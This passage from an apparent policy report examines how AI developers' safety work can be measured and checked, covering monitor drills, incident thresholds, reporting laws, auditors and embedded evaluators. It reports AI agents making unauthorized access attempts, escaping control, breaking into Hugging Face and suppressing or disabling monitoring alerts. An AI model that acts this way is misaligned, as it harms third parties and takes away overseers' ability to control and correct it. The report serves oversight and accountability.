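Before it has the answer, the company should postpone any release that depends on an overdue repair or on a safeguard that failed in the drills, and it should add reviewers or accept fewer projects. A two-week delay would do little harm if the drop turns out to be chance, far less than a release with weakened safeguards could do if it doesn't. The company should not order the reviewers to raise their detection rate, because the easiest way to do that is to learn where the drill team hides things.

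Larger drills would make the next decision easier because they could confirm smaller declines. With 50 planted faults a quarter, the company would have about a 60 percent chance of confirming a fall from 88 to 70 percent between two quarters. With about 2,000 a quarter, it would have an 80 percent chance of confirming a fall from 88 to 85 percent. Automated monitors can handle that many faults, but human reviewers could not. A refinery has no comparable way to test its barriers thousands of times.

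### Denominators when usage grows quickly

AI developers grow and change much faster than refineries, so both counts and rates are easy to misread. METR found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Suppose a company's agents make 20 unauthorized access attempts in one million hours of work, and a year later they make 30 in three million hours. The rate has halved, from 20 to 10 per million hours, so each hour of work seems safer, but the total has risen by half. The company needs both figures. The rate is better for judging its safeguards, but outsiders are exposed to all the attempts, so the total is better for judging the danger to them.

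The rate may also have fallen only because the mix of work changed. Suppose the original million hours were all long cybersecurity tests, and the later period had another million hours of those tests plus two million hours of simple coding tasks. If 28 of the 30 attempts occurred in the cybersecurity tests, the rate in those tests rose 40 percent, from 20 to 28 per million hours, even though the overall rate fell. Developers could report separately on work that combines capable models, access to tools and reduced safeguards.

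Monitoring coverage has the same weakness. If a developer monitors 990,000 hours of routine work but not 10,000 hours of risky tests, its coverage is 99 percent. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of internal agents before July, but it acknowledged that the expansion had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally had automated systems review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A useful coverage figure therefore has to distinguish monitoring that can stop an action from later review.

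Growth also puts pressure on the people who do the safety work. Suppose the imaginary company's projects doubled, and real faults like those in the drills doubled with them, from 40 to 80. If staff and monitors missed 12 percent in the first quarter and 30 percent in the second, the number missed would have risen from about 5 to 24. Either change looks less alarming on its own.

A developer can watch for this problem early by comparing its safety workload with its capacity to handle it. Anthropic's trouble in the spring began when new environments arrived faster than its systems could vet them. The number of unvetted environments per reviewer would probably have risen before any flawed environment affected a model.

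### Thresholds that trigger a decision

Managers can always find a reason to wait for one more quarter of data. Waiting is harder if the company has set a threshold and decided beforehand what it will do when an indicator crosses it. Campos and colleagues recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to compromise to meet a release date.

The imaginary company could follow a simple rule and investigate whenever it detects fewer than 40 of the 50 faults planted in a drill. If the true detection rate remains at 88 percent, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3 percent of quarters. If the rate falls to 70 percent, the rule will trigger one in about 92 percent of quarters. This works better than comparing each quarter with the previous one, because the previous result is also subject to chance. But the company has to know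 its normal rate, which requires several earlier drills of similar difficulty.

Even good thresholds produce false alarms when there are many of them. With 11 independent indicators and a 3 percent false alarm rate for each per quarter, at least one would cross its threshold by chance in about 28 percent of quarters, or roughly once a year. The first response should therefore be limited, such as a one-week investigation by someone outside the affected team. The developer can respond more strongly if the investigation confirms the problem or if related indicators get worse together, as they did in the example.

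Crossing some thresholds should stop work, as under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts. A similar rule could block a model's release while a repair to one of its critical safeguards is overdue, unless a named executive signs an exception. The exception would then appear in another indicator.

A company also needs a rule for when to resume normal work, because without one a pause tends to end when people get impatient. When Anthropic moved staff to security work in 2026, it set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its earlier projects. Most teams had met them by early summer.

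People can still disagree about whether an indicator has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A count of overdue repairs leaves less room for dispute than a judgment about how much AI is speeding up research. When a threshold requires judgment, a company should say in advance who decides and whether it will act on a plausible crossing or only on a certain one.

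Strict thresholds can also put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors have none. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage from its own September pause as a reason. Under the proposal, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Drill results would be relevant evidence of this, provided every company used faults of similar difficulty and someone other than the developer chose them.

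## What can safety indicators prove to a regulator or the public?

Safety indicators can show a regulator that a developer's safety work is failing, but they can rarely show that it is sound. A company can often get good figures as easily by overlooking problems as by preventing them. Good figures are convincing mainly when someone outside the company runs the test or checks the records.

### Affirmative safety

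*Affirmative safety* is the rule that a developer must show its activity is safe enough before proceeding, rather than a regulator having to show it is dangerous. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose this rule for the most capable AI systems. A regulator would list the main categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control over AI systems and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They cite nuclear power as a precedent, because a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

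Wasil and colleagues mostly want technical evidence about what a model does, how it works inside and how the developer trained it. They also want evidence about the organization's information security, safety culture and ability to respond to emergencies. For safety culture, they describe the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessments of nuclear plants, in which visiting experts watch staff at work, read documents, conduct interviews and surveys, and examine the organization's past decisions. A regulator could require an AI developer to score well enough in a similar independent assessment. But Wasil and colleagues don't specify what score would be enough, or how much a poor score should raise the estimated risk.

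No organizational indicator could directly confirm that the risk of catastrophe is within a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the limit were annual, a regulator would need about 300,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that a developer met it. A developer therefore has to divide its safety argument into smaller claims, some of which can be tested with indicators.

When failures are supposed to be rare, it takes far less data to refute a claim of safety than to confirm it. Suppose an organization claims that its monitors miss no more than one in 1,000 escape attempts. To support that claim with 95 percent confidence, it would have to simulate about 3,000 attempts without a miss. A regulator might need only 50 attempts to undermine the claim, because if it were true, the monitors would miss two or more of the 50 only about 0.1 percent of the time.

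### Why a bad figure is usually stronger evidence

Under-reporting makes good figures even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a regulator thinks a developer's safety organization is equally likely to be sound or decayed, and asks whether the developer met its target for repairing known faults. A sound organization meets the target in 90 percent of quarters and a decayed one in 20 percent. Suppose also that decayed organizations hide half of their misses, because staff leave faults unrecorded or mark unfinished repairs as closed. The table shows how likely the organization is to be sound, given the figure the regulator sees.

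| Reported result | If everyone reports accurately | If decayed organizations hide half their misses |
|---|---|---|
| Target met | 82% | 60% |
| Target missed | 11% | 20% |

When a developer reports accurately, a good figure is nearly as informative as a bad one. When it hides some missed targets, a good figure raises the probability by only 10 percentage points, while a bad one still lowers it by 30. A developer has little reason to invent a missed target, so the regulator can usually believe a report of one.

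This reasoning fails for incidents that a company has to search for. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A competitor that had never reviewed its test records could truthfully say it knew of no such incidents. If one developer finds 80 of its 100 incidents and another finds 5 of its 200, the second looks 16 times safer although it had twice as many incidents. A regulator therefore also needs to know how many test runs the company examined and how it examined them.

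The complaint's more serious allegation is that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. That allegation doesn't depend on the total, and OpenAI's own technical report describes several of those signs.

A good figure can also be strong evidence if the developer can't influence it. Suppose an outside team secretly plants 50 faults and the developer finds 44. A developer that detects 88 percent of such faults on average would find at least 44 about 61 percent of the time. One that detects 70 percent would do so about 0.25 percent of the time, so the result strongly favors the higher detection rate.

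But it applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, made a similar point about tests of AI models in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it was very difficult to make sure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

### What current rules would bring to light

As of December 2026, the main American and European rules require or encourage incident reports, descriptions of safety practices and some audits. None requires developers to regularly publish leading indicators, such as overdue repairs or faults missed in drills.

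California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at the Medicare portal would have to qualify on other grounds. Large developers also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's first annual report on incidents is due January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

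New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin when the company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did, so a company that doesn't examine its records may never trigger the deadline. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents, which gives the state a second source. Large developers must also submit summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, quarterly under current guidance, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. This requirement is the closest of the American rules to regular monitoring, but a summary of a company's own assessment is not a standard measure.

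Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Such an audit could reveal late reviews and repairs if the developer's safety policy sets deadlines for them, but a vague policy will leave the auditor little to check.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission was due to begin enforcing against general-purpose models in August 2026. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report serious incidents, some within two days, and to send regulators their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The code also comes closest to naming leading indicators, since its examples of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys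 in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that staff actively use. But these are only examples, and companies don't have to submit figures for them.

The White House accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is also voluntary. It calls for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board review by January 31, 2027. The accord asks companies to make sure problems get fixed, and a closure rate could measure whether they do. But it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business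 Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

### Who checks the figures?

Most of these rules start with what a company reports about itself. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first missing report or false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. These fines should discourage lying, but they give a company no reason to look for incidents it doesn't know about.

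#### Outside scorecards

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute has experts grade developers. In the summer 2025 edition, the experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, and the best grade was a C+. They relied on public documents and questionnaires that some companies filled in. In its answers, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government AI institutes as outside testers.

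A reader can check that kind of answer against published reports, and a common list of questions shows clearly which companies refuse to answer. But the graders can't inspect a company's repair records or find out whether staff ignored an alert. A company with a well-written safety policy may get a better grade than one that carefully follows a poorly written policy.

#### External auditors

An auditor with access to the records can prove more. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception by the company. Readers can use the level to judge how much to trust an audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) traces the scheme to AVERI, an institute that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched in January 2026.

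Auditors can also estimate how many incidents a company has missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose a company has recorded 60 incidents. An auditor who hasn't seen that list searches the original computer logs and finds 20 incidents, 12 of which are on the company's list. The list appears to contain about 60 percent of all incidents, so the estimated total is

(60 × 20) / 12 = 100

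The calculation assumes the two searches are independent. But both are likely to find the most conspicuous incidents, so the true total is probably higher than 100. The estimate is still more useful to a regulator than the company's figure of 60.

#### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four research organizations.

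Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests during a six-week pilot, described in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

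These assessors have much less access than employees do. They can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

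Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important omission for organizational safety. The assessors may learn a great deal about OpenAI's models and monitors without learning how many repairs are overdue or how often managers approve exceptions. OpenAI also says that METR recently stress-tested its monitors and may do so again on a broader scale. That test resembles the drill described above, in which an outsider plants the faults.

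Evaluators also need enough time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR's investigators at first had only two days on site to study the Hugging Face attack, though OpenAI later extended this to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

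Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay the firm for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so a critical report could cost Accenture more than the evaluation fee. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

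Evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access. As recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve full reports.

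Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI could still withhold evidence, but readers would at least know that something was missing.

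#### Employees

Employees may know about things that auditors didn't think to ask about, such as a review that a manager cut short. Their accounts don't depend on what the company chooses to report, but they are also selective and hard for outsiders to verify. An employee may have seen only part of a decision or have a grievance.

OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the company dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and that OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees' silence after such an episode is weak evidence that they have no concerns. SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, but employees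 will use them only if they trust them.

### Publication and candor

Publishing each company's incidents lets customers and regulators compare developers and can help competitors find the same fault. If OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only in a confidential report, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look for its own break-ins.

But a company's safety disclosures may be used against it in court. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A lawyer at a competitor could reasonably conclude that the company would be safer if it published less, or even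 looked less for problems.

The lawsuit is a less clear example of a company being punished for openness than OpenAI's reply suggests. The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If that is true, the company's secrecy also contributed to the lawsuit.

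Aviation has dealt with the same conflict for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes identifying details from the reports, publishes them and warns the industry about hazards. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and sends in a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.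 This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, which public authorities investigate openly.

NASA's voluntary reporting system is much better at revealing hazards than at measuring them. NASA warns that the number of reports does not show how often something happens, because reporting is voluntary. To measure risk, regulators and airlines need other data, including mandatory accident reports and the recordings aircraft make automatically.

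AI regulators could similarly publish serious incidents by company, as the oil industry's standard intended for its two most serious tiers, and collect near misses confidentially. Suppose a developer's staff know of 100 near misses and would report 30 for publication or 80 in confidence. With confidential reporting, engineers learn of 50 more near misses that might reveal a dangerous fault, but the public can't use near misses to compare companies. That comparison is worth losing because near-miss counts are hard to compare anyway. Confidentiality would be a poor choice for break-ins, which victims and the public need to know about even if disclosure embarrasses the developer.

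Confidentiality would be harder to maintain in AI than in aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so an unusual report could easily identify the company. Immunity could also give a company a reason to be careless. A pilot has little to gain from carelessness, but a developer might save a great deal of money by running poorly isolated tests and reporting each escape.

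The protection should therefore go to employees who report, and a developer should remain liable for faults it knew about and did not fix. The body that receives the reports should have no power to punish and should do no business with the developers. It would also need access to the original logs, because staff can report only what they have noticed.
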